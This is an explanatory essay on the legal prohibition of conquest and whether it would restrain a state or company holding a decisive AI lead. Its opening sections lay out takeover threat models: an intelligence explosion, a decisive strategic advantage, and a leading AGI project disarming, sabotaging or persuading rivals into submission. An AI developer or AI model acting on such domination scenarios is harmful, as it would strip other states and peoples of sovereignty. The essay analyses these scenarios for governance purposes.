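# The Prohibition of Conquest as a Restraint on States and Companies That Lead in AI

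## What is the prohibition of conquest, and why might it restrain whoever leads in AI?

The prohibition of conquest is the rule that no state may take another state's territory by force and keep it. For most of recorded history, a ruler who won land in war became its lawful owner, and other rulers accepted the new border. States gave up that principle in stages after the First World War, and in 1945 they adopted the Charter of the United Nations, whose Article 2(4) forbids force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Large conquests have been rare since then, though scholars dispute how much of this is due to the rule.

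Some researchers think that one state or company could get so far ahead in artificial intelligence that nobody could stop it from doing what it wanted. Whether the prohibition of conquest would restrain such an actor depends on how the rule restrains anyone, and on what that actor would want to do.

Conquest here means taking control of another state's territory by armed force with the aim of keeping it, as Iraq did to Kuwait in August 1990. Annexation is a state's legal claim that territory it has taken now belongs to it. The claim can cover land the state does not control. In September 2022, Russia announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions that its troops only partly held. Occupation is military control of foreign territory without a claim to own it, such as the Allied occupation of Japan from 1945 to 1952. Regime change replaces another state's government from outside without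 changing its borders, as when American troops removed Manuel Noriega from power in Panama in 1989. Occupation and regime change both give an outsider control over a country without moving a border, which matters if the outsider has little use for land.

### How a norm holds back a strong state

A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a certain kind should behave. The territorial integrity norm is the expectation that states will not change borders by force. If it restrains a powerful state, it does so through people, which can happen in three ways.

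The state's own officials, soldiers and voters may think conquest is wrong. A general who never considers invading a peaceful neighbour has followed the norm without noticing it. This kind of restraint requires nothing from other states, and it works no matter how weak the neighbours are.

Other states may also punish the conqueror by imposing sanctions, arming the victim or going to war. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait within seven months of the invasion. Punishment requires someone able to hurt the conqueror, so it becomes less effective the stronger the conqueror is relative to other states.

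Other states may also refuse to recognise what a conqueror takes. Turkish troops took northern Cyprus in 1974, and only Turkey recognises the state that Turkish Cypriots declared there in 1983. This leaves buyers and lenders unsure what a title deed from that state's government is worth. How much a lack of recognition hurts a conqueror depends on how much it needs trade, money and agreements from others.

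The prohibition of conquest is both a law and a norm, and the two differ in strength from case to case. The law consists of treaties, practice that states accept as binding, and court rulings that interpret both. The norm consists of what people expect and what outrages them. The norm against using nuclear weapons is stronger than the law, since no nuclear power has used one in war since 1945 even though no treaty these states have joined bans them outright from doing so. For seizures of small territories, the norm is weaker than the law. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter protects a remote islet as fully as a capital city, but states have continued to seize small pieces of land, often successfully. A new kind of act made possible by AI could therefore offend the norm even if the law's wording doesn't cover it, or be covered by that wording without striking anyone as conquest.

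### What an AI lead is, and how it could grow

An AI lead is the gap in capability between the most capable AI systems and those of the nearest competitor. Analysts usually measure it in months, as the time since the leader's systems could first do what the follower's can do now. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that the gap might reach nine months. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *China closes the technology gap with the US*, quote Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile". No state now has an advantage that would let it dominate all the others.

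A lead of months in AI could grow into a much larger advantage. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how. AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them. As the systems take over more of the research, each improvement enlarges the workforce that produces the next one. Once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. An intelligence explosion would occur if this loop compressed years of progress into months or less.

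Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on what economists call the returns to research effort, r, which compares the growth of the research workforce with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress fades if r is below 1, continues at a constant rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from past AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

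That changes how much advantage a lead of a few months gives. If capability grows exponentially, as A(t) = A₀·e^(kt), a leader who is T months ahead has e^(kT) times the follower's capability, and the ratio stays fixed while both keep growing at that rate. If the growth rate k rises, the same T-month lead gives a growing ratio. At ten times today's pace, six months would bring as much progress as about five years do now. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, counts this widening gap among the dangers of self-improving AI because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

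The estimates of r rest on limited data, experiments may need ever more computing power as models grow, and a single training run can take three months or more. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) ran simulations across the uncertain inputs and found a self-sustaining explosion in 49% of them. Ord argues that the most extreme growth, which heads for infinity at a fixed date, requires the time for each trip round the loop to shrink towards zero. An explosive phase would probably end when developers could not shorten that time any further.

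Better software alone does not let its owner dominate others, so arguments that it could lead to dominance usually rely on faster technological and industrial growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI systems doing research could produce a century of technological progress in under a decade, and that robots able to build factories and more robots would then expand industry very quickly. If technology had advanced ten times faster in the 1940s, the Manhattan Project would have gone from launch to Hiroshima in about three months, while diplomats and lawyers still worked at human speed.

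*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that link. It describes one view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and that robotics is advancing too slowly to turn clever designs into stockpiles quickly. Followers can also learn from the leader's models, and the big laboratories probably cannot rule out theft. The Chinese case partly supports this. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap, if it could not closely follow American work. A leader whose discoveries leak at that rate will find it hard to get far enough ahead to ignore everyone else.

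### Decisive strategic advantage

In the extreme case, an AI leader would have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which *Superintelligence* (2014) defines as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An actor could have this advantage and still leave everyone alone. If it used the advantage, the result would be what Bostrom had earlier called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, whose powers would include the allocation of territory. To restrain such a leader, the prohibition of conquest would have to work while the leader could dominate the others but had not yet done so.

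The closest historical case may be the American atomic monopoly after 1945. Readers debated it in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group thread on Bostrom's book. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its land, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Nobody can settle the question even eighty years later, and a leader who cannot tell whether an advantage is decisive still has reason to fear punishment.

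Nuclear weapons raise the threshold for a decisive strategic advantage today. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which AI lets a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still work, from a "strategic monopoly", which would upset the nuclear balance. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Under subnuclear dominance, a nuclear-armed rival can still threaten devastating retaliation, but a state without nuclear weapons has no such deterrent of its own.

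### What a leader might do with it

Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (January 2026) gives the most concrete list of acts that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be able to carry out. AGI is roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than that. Whoever runs the first AGI project would by default decide what its systems obey. Forethought argues that if a large enough intelligence explosion followed, the project could become a world government in practice unless others checked it quickly. The table sorts the acts on Forethought's list by how closely each resembles conquest.

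| Possible act | Does it look like conquest? |
|---|---|
| Building its own army very rapidly | It looks like preparation for conquest, but arming is not taking territory |
| Disarming all other military powers without bloodshed | In part: it strips a state of its defences but takes no land |
| Using force to stop others from developing superintelligence | In part: it may involve an armed attack, but the target is a project and not a province |
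| Seizing the resources of space and shutting others out | In part: it resembles a land grab, but no state owns the land |
| Using sabotage to stop others from developing superintelligence | No: the damage may be secret, and borders stay put |
| Using persuasion to stop others from developing superintelligence | No |
| Automating more than 99% of the economy | No |
| Manoeuvring others into doing what it wants without military force | No |

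Forethought calls the list speculative and the note closer to work in progress, from a line of research that its author does not plan to pursue. The note also includes the possibility that competitors soon catch up and not much happens. According to the note, a private company is the least likely candidate because its own government starts with far more hard power and can take it over. Other countries could threaten a leading state with war or withhold parts it needs to make chips. The list is best read as a set of examples of what overwhelming power might look like, and it gives no odds. For space, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse give rough odds in an abstract on Forethought's *Our research* page. They estimate about an 85% chance that growth in space gives the first mover a big but recoverable lead, and about a 5% chance that it enables a decisive strategic advantage.

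None of these acts is conquest in the strict sense. Disarmament is probably the closest. A conquering army disarms the defenders and then occupies their territory, but an AI leader that had disarmed everyone might see no point in occupying it. Persuasion is the furthest from conquest, and whether it could achieve the same result alone is unknown. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists that among its open research questions.

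In such a world, some of the three restraints weaken more than others. Chan and colleagues write that checks between states work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. Punishment therefore loses its force when it is most needed. Refusing to recognise a gain does little against a leader that claims no territory. The third restraint, the conscience of the leader's own people, remains but may also count for less, because automating the functions of a state reduces the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

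A leader might still find the prohibition useful. Countries outside the first AGI project could steal its models, cut corners on safety or launch strikes if they expected the project to end up ruling them, so Forethought wants them to receive credible reassurances about their sovereignty. The prohibition is an obvious place to start because nearly every state already accepts it. But a promise not to invade offers little reassurance if the leader has other ways to dominate. States made the rule to stop armies from crossing borders, and it may not fit an actor that can disarm, outproduce or persuade its neighbours without sending an army.

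## What exactly does international law forbid?

International law forbids states from attacking one another, annexing land they have taken by force, coercing other states on matters those states have the right to decide, and subjecting other peoples to foreign rule. A leader in AI could break one of these rules without breaking the others. The ban on annexation has the most complicated history.

### The right of conquest

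Under the right of conquest, a state that had taken territory in war and held it securely gained title to it, meaning legal standing as sovereign over it, whether or not the loser agreed. The right gave no state a claim to a neighbour's land in advance, but conquerors did not need one, because before the twentieth century international law regulated war without forbidding it.

Many jurists thought the right of conquest unjust, since it rewarded the stronger army whatever the merits of its cause. But no court or police force stood above the states, so the simplest way to settle who owned a province was to look at who controlled it. If title had stayed with the side that deserved to win, an undeserving victor would have had little reason to make peace. The American jurist Henry Wheaton observed in the nineteenth century that almost every European nation had originally gained its territory by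 conquest. Lawyers could hardly reject the rule without casting doubt on most of Europe's borders.

The French Revolution gave rise to a different objection to conquest. If a government needs the consent of the people it governs, a victor cannot acquire a population by taking its land. France's revolutionary government denounced conquest, though French armies soon conquered much of Europe. When Germany annexed Alsace-Lorraine after the war of 1870–71, most critics accepted that Germany had been entitled to fight but objected that the annexation ignored the inhabitants' wishes. Lawyers who shared this view also began to distinguish occupation from conquest, a distinction Britain did not adopt until well into the twentieth century.

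### How states gave it up

The first sustained campaign against conquest came from Latin America, where newly independent states feared reconquest by Europe and later feared the United States. From 1810 they promised to respect one another's territory, and in Panama in 1826 they signed treaties guaranteeing their borders collectively. At the first International Conference of American States, in 1889–90, every delegation except the United States supported a text ruling out conquest. The compromise that followed, based on arbitration, never entered into force.

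After the First World War, it was still unclear whether international law allowed states to annex conquered territory. The victors put the losers' colonies under League of Nations mandates instead of annexing them, but several governments had secretly agreed during the war to divide enemy territory. Under Article 10 of the League's Covenant, which took effect in 1920, members undertook to respect each other's territorial integrity and political independence and to preserve them against aggression. The Covenant still allowed a state to go to war after following certain procedures, and lawyers disagreed about whether it could then annex territory. Some thought Article 10 prohibited annexation altogether, while others thought a state could still annex territory after a war of self-defence, or even after any lawful war.

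The Kellogg-Briand Pact, officially the *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War* (1928), went further in restricting war but did less to protect territory. Fifteen governments signed it in Paris, condemning "recourse to war for the solution of international controversies" and renouncing war as an instrument of national policy. The Pact does not mention territory, and the negotiators dropped a ban on annexation that had appeared in an early draft. A state that had fought in self-defence could therefore still claim a right to keep the land it captured, and the Pact did not settle who owned land captured in an illegal war.

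Japan was one of the fifteen. Its army seized Manchuria in 1931, and the next year Japan set up a state there called Manchukuo, which it presented as the free choice of the local population. China called it a puppet. The American Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, responded in 1932 by announcing that the United States would not recognise transfers of territory that resulted from aggression. This became known as the Stimson doctrine, although Latin American states had been drafting a similar duty for decades. In 1933 the Montevideo Convention made this duty a treaty obligation for the Americas. It declared state territory inviolable and obliged its parties not to recognise acquisitions made by force.

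Japan held Manchuria until its defeat in 1945, despite non-recognition. But it still pretended that the Manchurians had chosen their new government. Once conquest was disreputable, conquerors had a reason to claim that the conquered had consented, and a state or company that leads in AI and has great powers of persuasion might make that claim far more convincingly than Japan did.

### Article 2(4), phrase by phrase

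The UN Charter of 1945 replaced the Pact's ban on war with a ban on force. This closed a loophole that Japan had used when it called its Manchurian campaign an "incident" rather than a war.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires UN members to refrain "in their international relations" from the threat or use of force. The quoted phrase limits the rule to dealings between states, so a government that shells its own rebels does not break it, though it may break other laws. The rule is also part of customary international law, the practice that states accept as binding, so it covers states outside the UN too.

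Most lawyers read "force" as armed force, though some governments have wanted the word to include economic pressure. The leading judgment on its meaning came in 1986, when the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled on a complaint by Nicaragua against the United States. American forces or agents had laid mines in Nicaraguan waters and attacked ports, oil installations and a naval base. The United States had also backed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The Court held that the mining and the attacks were uses of force. Although the contras did their own fighting, it held that arming and training them also involved the threat or use of force, but that merely giving them money did not.

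Article 2(4) also forbids threats of force, but a show of strength is not automatically a threat. The Court was not satisfied that United States military manoeuvres near Nicaragua's borders broke the rule in the circumstances. In a later opinion, it explained that a stated readiness to use force is an unlawful threat if using that force would be unlawful. Under that test, an AI leader that built an enormous robot army but announced no plans for it would probably not break Article 2(4).

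The next words protect "the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". An armed incursion can violate territorial integrity even if the intruders claim no land and leave the next day. Political independence covers a state's government and policies, so the article forbids regime change by force as well as conquest. "Political independence" may be the most important phrase in the article for an AI leader with little use for land. The final words add force used "in any other manner inconsistent with" the UN's purposes. Most lawyers read them as ruling out the argument that a limited strike is lawful because it moves no border and topples no government.

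### The two exceptions

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". The state may use only necessary and proportionate force, and it must immediately report what it does to the Security Council. An ally may join in only if the victim has declared itself attacked and asked for help.

In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice set a fairly high threshold for an armed attack. Sending armed bands across a border qualifies if the operation is on the scale of an attack by regular troops, but supplying rebels with weapons does not. A state can therefore suffer an unlawful use of force too minor to count as an armed attack, and Article 51 then gives it no right to respond with force. A strong state that keeps its harassment below the threshold leaves weaker states with few lawful ways to respond.

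The United States claimed it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels had received weapons through Nicaragua. The Court found that this flow of weapons was not an armed attack and that no significant amount had arrived since early 1981. American operations began late that year, months after the Salvadoran rebels' main offensive had failed. El Salvador did not publicly declare itself the victim of an armed attack until August 1984, and the United States never sent the Security Council a report. An AI leader that sabotaged a rival's laboratory would have an even weaker claim to self-defense, since building an AI system is not an armed attack. The Court expressed no view on whether a state may strike first when an attack is imminent.

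The other exception is authorisation by the Security Council, which can order or permit military action to restore peace. The coalition that freed Kuwait relied on an authorisation the Council gave in November 1990. The United States and China are among the five permanent members, each of which can veto such a decision, so the Council cannot authorise force against either of today's leading AI powers without that state's agreement.

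### Is the ban on annexation a separate rule?

Article 2(4) regulates what a state may do with its army, but it does not directly settle who owns the land when the fighting stops. In the Columbia Law School interview *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law*, Hakimi calls the ban on forcible annexation "foundational" to modern international law. She and Ingrid Brunk of Vanderbilt Law School argued in 2024 that this ban is a separate rule about title to land, and that lawyers have wrongly treated it as part of the rule on force.

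Their main evidence is a gap in the Charter. Nothing in Article 2(4) clearly prevents a state that fights lawfully in self-defence from keeping the land it takes. Respected lawyers of the time believed that such a state could keep it. Robert Jennings, later president of the International Court of Justice, wrote in 1946 that the Allies would undoubtedly have had a legal right to annex Germany after its surrender. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that drafts and clarifies international law, seems to have assumed the same, since its drafts of 1949 and 1954 condemned annexation only when a state carried it out by unlawful means.

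Brunk and Hakimi credit newly independent states in Asia and Africa with closing the gap. Some of these states expected powerful countries to have too much influence over which wars counted as lawful. A ban that covered only conquest in unlawful wars would have protected them poorly. Their campaign led the UN General Assembly to adopt, without a vote, the *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970), usually called the Friendly Relations Declaration. It bars any state from acquiring another's territory by "the threat or use of force", with no exception for lawful force.

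The wording around that provision supports their reading. The sentence just before it forbids military occupation resulting from force "in contravention of the provisions of the Charter", but the sentence on acquisition has no such qualification. Under the Declaration, then, a state fighting in self-defence may occupy enemy land for a time but may not keep it. Other clauses preserve the Security Council's powers, earlier valid treaties and the Charter's rules on lawful force, but none of them gives a state that fought in self-defence a right to annex.

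General Assembly declarations do not bind states as treaties do, but they carry legal weight as evidence of the rules that states accept. The International Court of Justice used the 1970 text this way in the Nicaragua case. The Court takes a different view from Brunk and Hakimi on the source of the annexation ban. In a 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in occupied Palestinian territory, it called the illegality of acquiring territory by force a "corollary" of the Charter's principles on force. *All West Bank annexation proposals are illegal*, published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, likewise argues that Article 2(4) itself makes annexation illegal for all 193 UN members by prohibiting force.

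Both views forbid annexation after an ordinary war of aggression, but they can differ after a war of self-defence. Israel took the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967, and in 2019 its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued that states which start wars of aggression cannot reclaim the territory they lose. That argument has some merit if annexation is illegal only because the war behind it was illegal, but none if annexation is banned by a separate rule. Someone who derives the ban from Article 2(4) can still reject Netanyahu's argument by reading the 1970 text into the Charter, as some scholars do, but a separate rule makes that step unnecessary.

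A rival might attack a state that leads in AI, hoping to destroy its data centres before the rival's own position became hopeless. The leading state could lawfully defend itself and might win within days. If Brunk and Hakimi are right, it would still have to give back all the territory it took.

They also want the ban to cover land that a state acquires by coercion short of force, and they cite China's pressure around disputed reefs and islets in the South China Sea, which may not always amount to force. The 1970 text refers to the threat or use of force, so it does not clearly support this proposed reading of the law.

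On either view, the ban applies to a state that claims land as its own. A leader that ran a country through a compliant local government, without claiming its land, would probably not break the ban, though it would have broken Article 2(4) if it had used force to install that government. A state cannot always escape the ban by avoiding the word "annexation". In the 2004 opinion, the Court warned that the wall and the arrangements around it could become permanent, which would amount to annexation in fact.

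### What other states must do about it

The 1970 Declaration turned Stimson's policy into a general duty that no state may recognise a territorial gain made by force "as legal". Non-aligned states wanted a stronger duty. Syria's delegate objected to the words "as legal" because they seemed to let governments accept a conqueror's control in practice while denying its legal title. Western states refused to go further. If a state that leads in AI annexed territory, a country that depends on its AI systems could therefore go on buying them as long as it did not recognise the annexation as lawful.

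A conqueror cannot avoid non-recognition by forcing the defeated state to sign a treaty giving up the land. Under the older law, a peace treaty imposed on a defeated state could transfer territory. ACLRC (2025), a Canadian civil liberties research centre, notes that Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties now makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the Charter's principles. Territory can still change hands with real consent. The Friendly Relations Declaration lists integration with another state among the options open to a people, if it chooses freely.

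Conquest has heavier legal consequences if the rule against it is a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*). The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022) defines this as a norm that states as a whole accept as allowing no exceptions, and that only a later norm of the same rank can change. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void. A state cannot exempt itself by having objected from the start, as it sometimes can with ordinary custom, and it cannot plead necessity or any other excuse. After a serious breach, all states must cooperate by lawful means to end it, and none may recognise the result as lawful or help to maintain it. This last duty is stricter than the one in the 1970 Declaration, because supplying the conqueror could count as help.

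The Commission attached a list of eight peremptory norms to its conclusions. The list includes the right of self-determination and the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture, but not the ban on annexation. Brunk and Hakimi regard this omission as a mistake that makes the rule look less important than it is, and they note that the Commission had earlier suggested that the ban on annexation was a peremptory norm.

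The omission is weak evidence that the rule is not peremptory, because the Commission described the list as incomplete and filled it with norms it had previously called peremptory. *One step forward two steps back*, on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, criticises the Commission for compiling the list without applying the test in its own conclusions. Governments have also been cautious, with many delegates in a United Nations debate on the subject asking for more clarity about how to interpret such norms.

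The annexation ban's absence from the list would change little in most cases. An annexation that follows an aggressive war already involves a breach of the listed ban on aggression, and annexing a population against its will breaches the listed right of self-determination. The case is less clear when a state lawfully defending itself takes land with few or no inhabitants. The ban on aggression does not apply then, and self-determination offers a less obvious argument, so whether the stricter duties follow could depend on the rank of the annexation ban itself.

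### Coercion without conquest

The rule of non-intervention can apply even when no state uses armed force. The UN Charter does not explicitly state the rule for relations between states, but the International Court of Justice treats it as customary law. In 1949 the Court rejected Britain's claim that it had a right to enter Albanian waters to collect evidence about mines that had damaged its ships. The Court observed that such a right "would be reserved for the most powerful States".

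In the Nicaragua judgment, the Court set out a two-part test for prohibited intervention. The intervention must concern a matter that a state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political, economic, social and cultural system or its foreign policy. It must also use coercion, which the Court called "the very essence" of prohibited intervention. A state may criticise another's foreign policy, offer aid to change it or refuse to cooperate with it, but it may not force the other state to change it.

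American support for the contras met both parts of the test. The contras wanted to overthrow Nicaragua's government, and the United States backed them to force that government to change its policies. The Court did not need to decide whether the United States also wanted the government to fall. Strictly humanitarian aid was lawful, but funding the rebels was unlawful intervention even though it was not a use of force. The rule against intervention therefore covers some acts that Article 2(4) does not.

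The test is less helpful outside cases of this kind. The Court defined only the aspects of the rule it needed to settle the dispute, and it was dealing mainly with armed rebels, where coercion is easy to spot. It did not say how much pressure short of violence counts as coercion. If an AI leader threatened to shut down a country's power grid unless the country changed its foreign policy, the threat would clearly meet both parts of the test. If the leader instead offered the country a bargain it needed too much to refuse, lawyers would disagree about whether the offer did.

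The 1970 Declaration is worded more broadly. It forbids a state to use economic, political or other measures to coerce another into subordinating "the exercise of its sovereign rights". Its provision on self-determination comes closer than any other part of the Declaration to describing domination without invasion. Under that provision, every people may choose its political status and pursue its development without outside interference, and subjecting a people to "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation" violates that right.

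The drafters, however, were thinking mainly of colonies. They specifically required states to refrain from "forcible action" that deprives a people of the right to self-determination. Today the whole population of an independent state has that right too, but lawyers have no settled test for when foreign influence becomes domination. The table compares the four rules.

| Rule | What it protects | What act triggers it |
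|---|---|---|
| Ban on force, Article 2(4) | A state's territory and political independence | Using or threatening armed force, except in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation |
| Ban on annexation | A state's title to its land | Claiming territory acquired by the threat or use of force, even in a lawful war if Brunk and Hakimi are right |
| Non-intervention | A state's freedom to choose its own system and foreign policy | Coercing the state over such a choice, with or without force |
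| Self-determination | A people's freedom to decide its political status | Subjecting the people to foreign rule or domination, most clearly by force |

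## How much has conquest declined since 1945?

States have conquered far fewer whole countries and much less land since 1945 than before, but attempts to seize small areas have stayed fairly common. Researchers have tracked wars that moved borders, states that disappeared, land that changed hands, and attempts to take land. A state or company that leads in AI would want some kinds of conquest more than others, so it matters which kinds became rare.

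### Wars that moved borders

The best-known count is by the political scientist Mark Zacher. His paper *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001) lists wars between states over territory since 1648 and notes which ones redistributed land. The last two columns below are calculated from his counts by division.

| Period | Territorial wars | Wars that redistributed territory | Share | Redistributing wars per decade |
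|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% | 2.3 |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 1.9 |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% | 5.7 |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 2.2 |

For almost three centuries, about four in five territorial wars ended with land changing hands. After 1945, fewer than one in three did.

The last column shows a smaller decline. Wars that moved borders became much rarer than between 1918 and 1945, but only about as rare as in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The share fell so far partly because states fought more territorial wars, about seven per decade compared with fewer than three before 1918. If historians have recorded small wars more thoroughly in recent decades, some of that increase, and so some of the fall in the share, comes from better records.

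There were also many more states after 1945 that could fight each other. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, notes that the world had about a third as many states between 1816 and 1945 as it has today. With a steady number of wars that moved borders, more states means a lower risk for each one, perhaps half the nineteenth-century level.

Territorial claims have also declined. *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims* (Hensel and Frederick 2017) uses a dataset of claims between 1816 and 2001. It counts a claim when a state's recognised government explicitly calls for annexing land that another state holds, even if only in secret documents, as Nazi Germany often did. The number of active claims rose through the nineteenth century, peaked around the First World War, then fell and levelled off. Since the number of states kept growing, claims per state fell sharply.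 This decline would reduce conquest even if governments were as ready as ever to fight over the claims that remain.

Zacher gives a war over a single valley the same weight as a war that destroys a country. He also leaves out colonial campaigns against peoples whom Europeans did not treat as states. Both choices limit what the table can show about the scale of conquest.

### States that disappeared

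Tanisha Fazal, also a political scientist, counts state deaths. She defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. The death is violent if it results from conquest or military occupation. A state can also die peacefully, as East Germany did when it joined West Germany in 1990.

From 1816 to 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. Fazal's *State Death* lists Paraguay, which lost a war against Argentina and Brazil in 1870, and Korea, which Japan annexed in 1910, among the states that died. At the same pace, about 25 states would have disappeared between 1945 and 2022, even without allowing for the larger number of states. Instead, *State Death* found that violent takeovers of states largely stopped. North Vietnam's absorption of South Vietnam in 1975 is a rare later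 case. Iraq's attempt to absorb Kuwait failed within months.

About half the states that lost their independence through violence since 1816 later regained it. Fazal finds that nationalist resistance to the conqueror is an important predictor of which states regain independence.

Such counts depend on which countries qualify as states. The Correlates of War, an academic project that collects data on war, counts a country as a state before 1920 only if Britain and France had diplomatic missions there. That rule excludes precolonial Indian states such as Punjab and Sindh, which signed treaties with Britain but never exchanged embassies with it. Fazal argues that when Britain did not open a mission in a state, it often went on to invade. A list based on diplomatic missions therefore omits many of the states most likely to be conquered and makes conquest before 1945 look rarer than it was.

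Douglas Lemke, another political scientist, has gone further by collecting data going back to 1810 on "territorial contenders", which include groups that control territory but lack outside recognition as states. According to a note on his book from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, death rates after 1945 appear to have fallen more for these contenders than for sovereign states. Conquest may therefore have declined more than lists of recognised states suggest.

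### How much land changed hands

In *The Internationalists* (2017), Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro compare the area conquered from 1816 to 1928 with the area conquered after 1948. They end the first period in 1928 because they trace the change to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of that year, according to *what's the difference?* (2022), a blog post by The Weaker Party that compares their account with Fazal's.

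In the earlier period, states conquered an average of about 295,000 square kilometres a year, roughly eleven times the area of Crimea. After 1948 the average fell by 95%, to about 15,000 square kilometres. Hathaway and Shapiro also estimate that, before the Pact, an average state had a 1.33% chance of losing territory to conquest in any given year, or about once in 75 years. After 1948 the chance was 0.17%, or about once in six centuries.

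The fall in area conquered probably overstates how much states changed their behaviour. At 295,000 square kilometres a year, conquests from 1816 to 1928 would total about 33 million square kilometres, which is more than the area of Africa and almost certainly includes a great deal of colonial expansion. By 1948 the European empires had little left to take, and they soon began to break up. The estimate of risk per state is less sensitive to a few enormous colonial gains, and it also fell by almost nine-tenths.

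Area is a poor measure of small seizures. If states took a hundred one-square-kilometre islets every year, the post-1948 average would rise by less than 1%. Hathaway and Shapiro built on the records that became Correlates of War's *Territorial Change (v6)*, which now covers 1816 to 2018. Those records cover transfers of territory, so they omit attempts that fail before any transfer.

### Small seizures

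Dan Altman defines a conquest attempt as any armed seizure of another state's land that is meant to last, whether or not it succeeds and however small the territory. The Dickey Center at Dartmouth College reports that his 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, draws on 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, or about one every seven months.

*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) agrees with earlier work that attempts to conquer entire states became rare after 1945. But it finds that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier scholars had thought, and that seizures of small, thinly populated and undefended places did not decline at all. Those scholars had concluded that conquest fell sharply after 1945 and almost ended after 1975. Altman's record starts in 1918, so he compares the later period with the exceptionally violent years before 1945. That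 comparison should make almost any kind of conquest look rarer after 1945, which makes the persistence of small seizures more striking.

Since 1945, states attempting conquest have also more often seized a small area and then tried to avoid a war, whereas before they often started a war and then sought to occupy a large territory. Seizing land this way is called a *fait accompli*. The attacker takes it before the victim can respond, and the victim must then either accept the loss or start a larger fight to reverse it. Altman's *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) had already argued that states usually gain territory by taking it and seldom by threatening a rival into handing it over.

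Attackers benefit from choosing targets whose owners will probably not fight for them. Altman found that they increasingly chose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. If nobody dies in the seizure, the victim's government faces less pressure to retaliate, and it must decide whether a place most of its citizens have never visited is worth a war. The attacker still risks war, and according to the New Books Network podcast's introduction to an interview with Altman, he found that miscalculated seizures started many of the wars since 1945.

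Argentina miscalculated in this way in April 1982, when it landed troops on the Falkland Islands, a British territory with about 1,800 inhabitants and fewer than a hundred marines. Argentina's ruling generals did not expect Britain to fight for the islands. Britain sent a fleet and retook them in a war that killed about 900 people. Pakistan made a similar mistake in 1999, when its troops occupied mountain posts near Kargil, in Kashmir, that Indian soldiers had left for the winter. India fought to recover them, although both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before.

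*The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (O'Mahoney, 2024) also gives evidence that the method of conquest has changed. It reports that conquests, boundary changes, peace treaties and declarations of war have declined or disappeared. The wars that remain are increasingly *faits accomplis*, and other states often refuse to recognise their results as legal. A government that seizes a reef today can therefore expect to hold it without ever getting a treaty that settles ownership.

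### Why states seize places of little value

To explain small seizures, Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that attackers more often take territory to be seen taking it than for its oil or minerals or because their ethnic kin live there. They found that material and ethnic value largely fail to explain why disputes since 1945 turned into conquest attempts.

One theory traces many conquest attempts to ambition within armed forces. An officer who captures a disputed hill may gain a promotion or a political career, even if the hill is worth nothing to the country. If this theory is right, seizures should be more likely where the military has more political power.

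The Falklands and Kargil wars both fit the theory. Argentina was under military rule, and its leaders badly needed a popular success during an economic crisis. Pakistan's army commanders planned the Kargil operation, and how much the prime minister knew is still disputed. These cases illustrate the theory but do little to test it, because it is easy to find ambition among generals after a war has happened.

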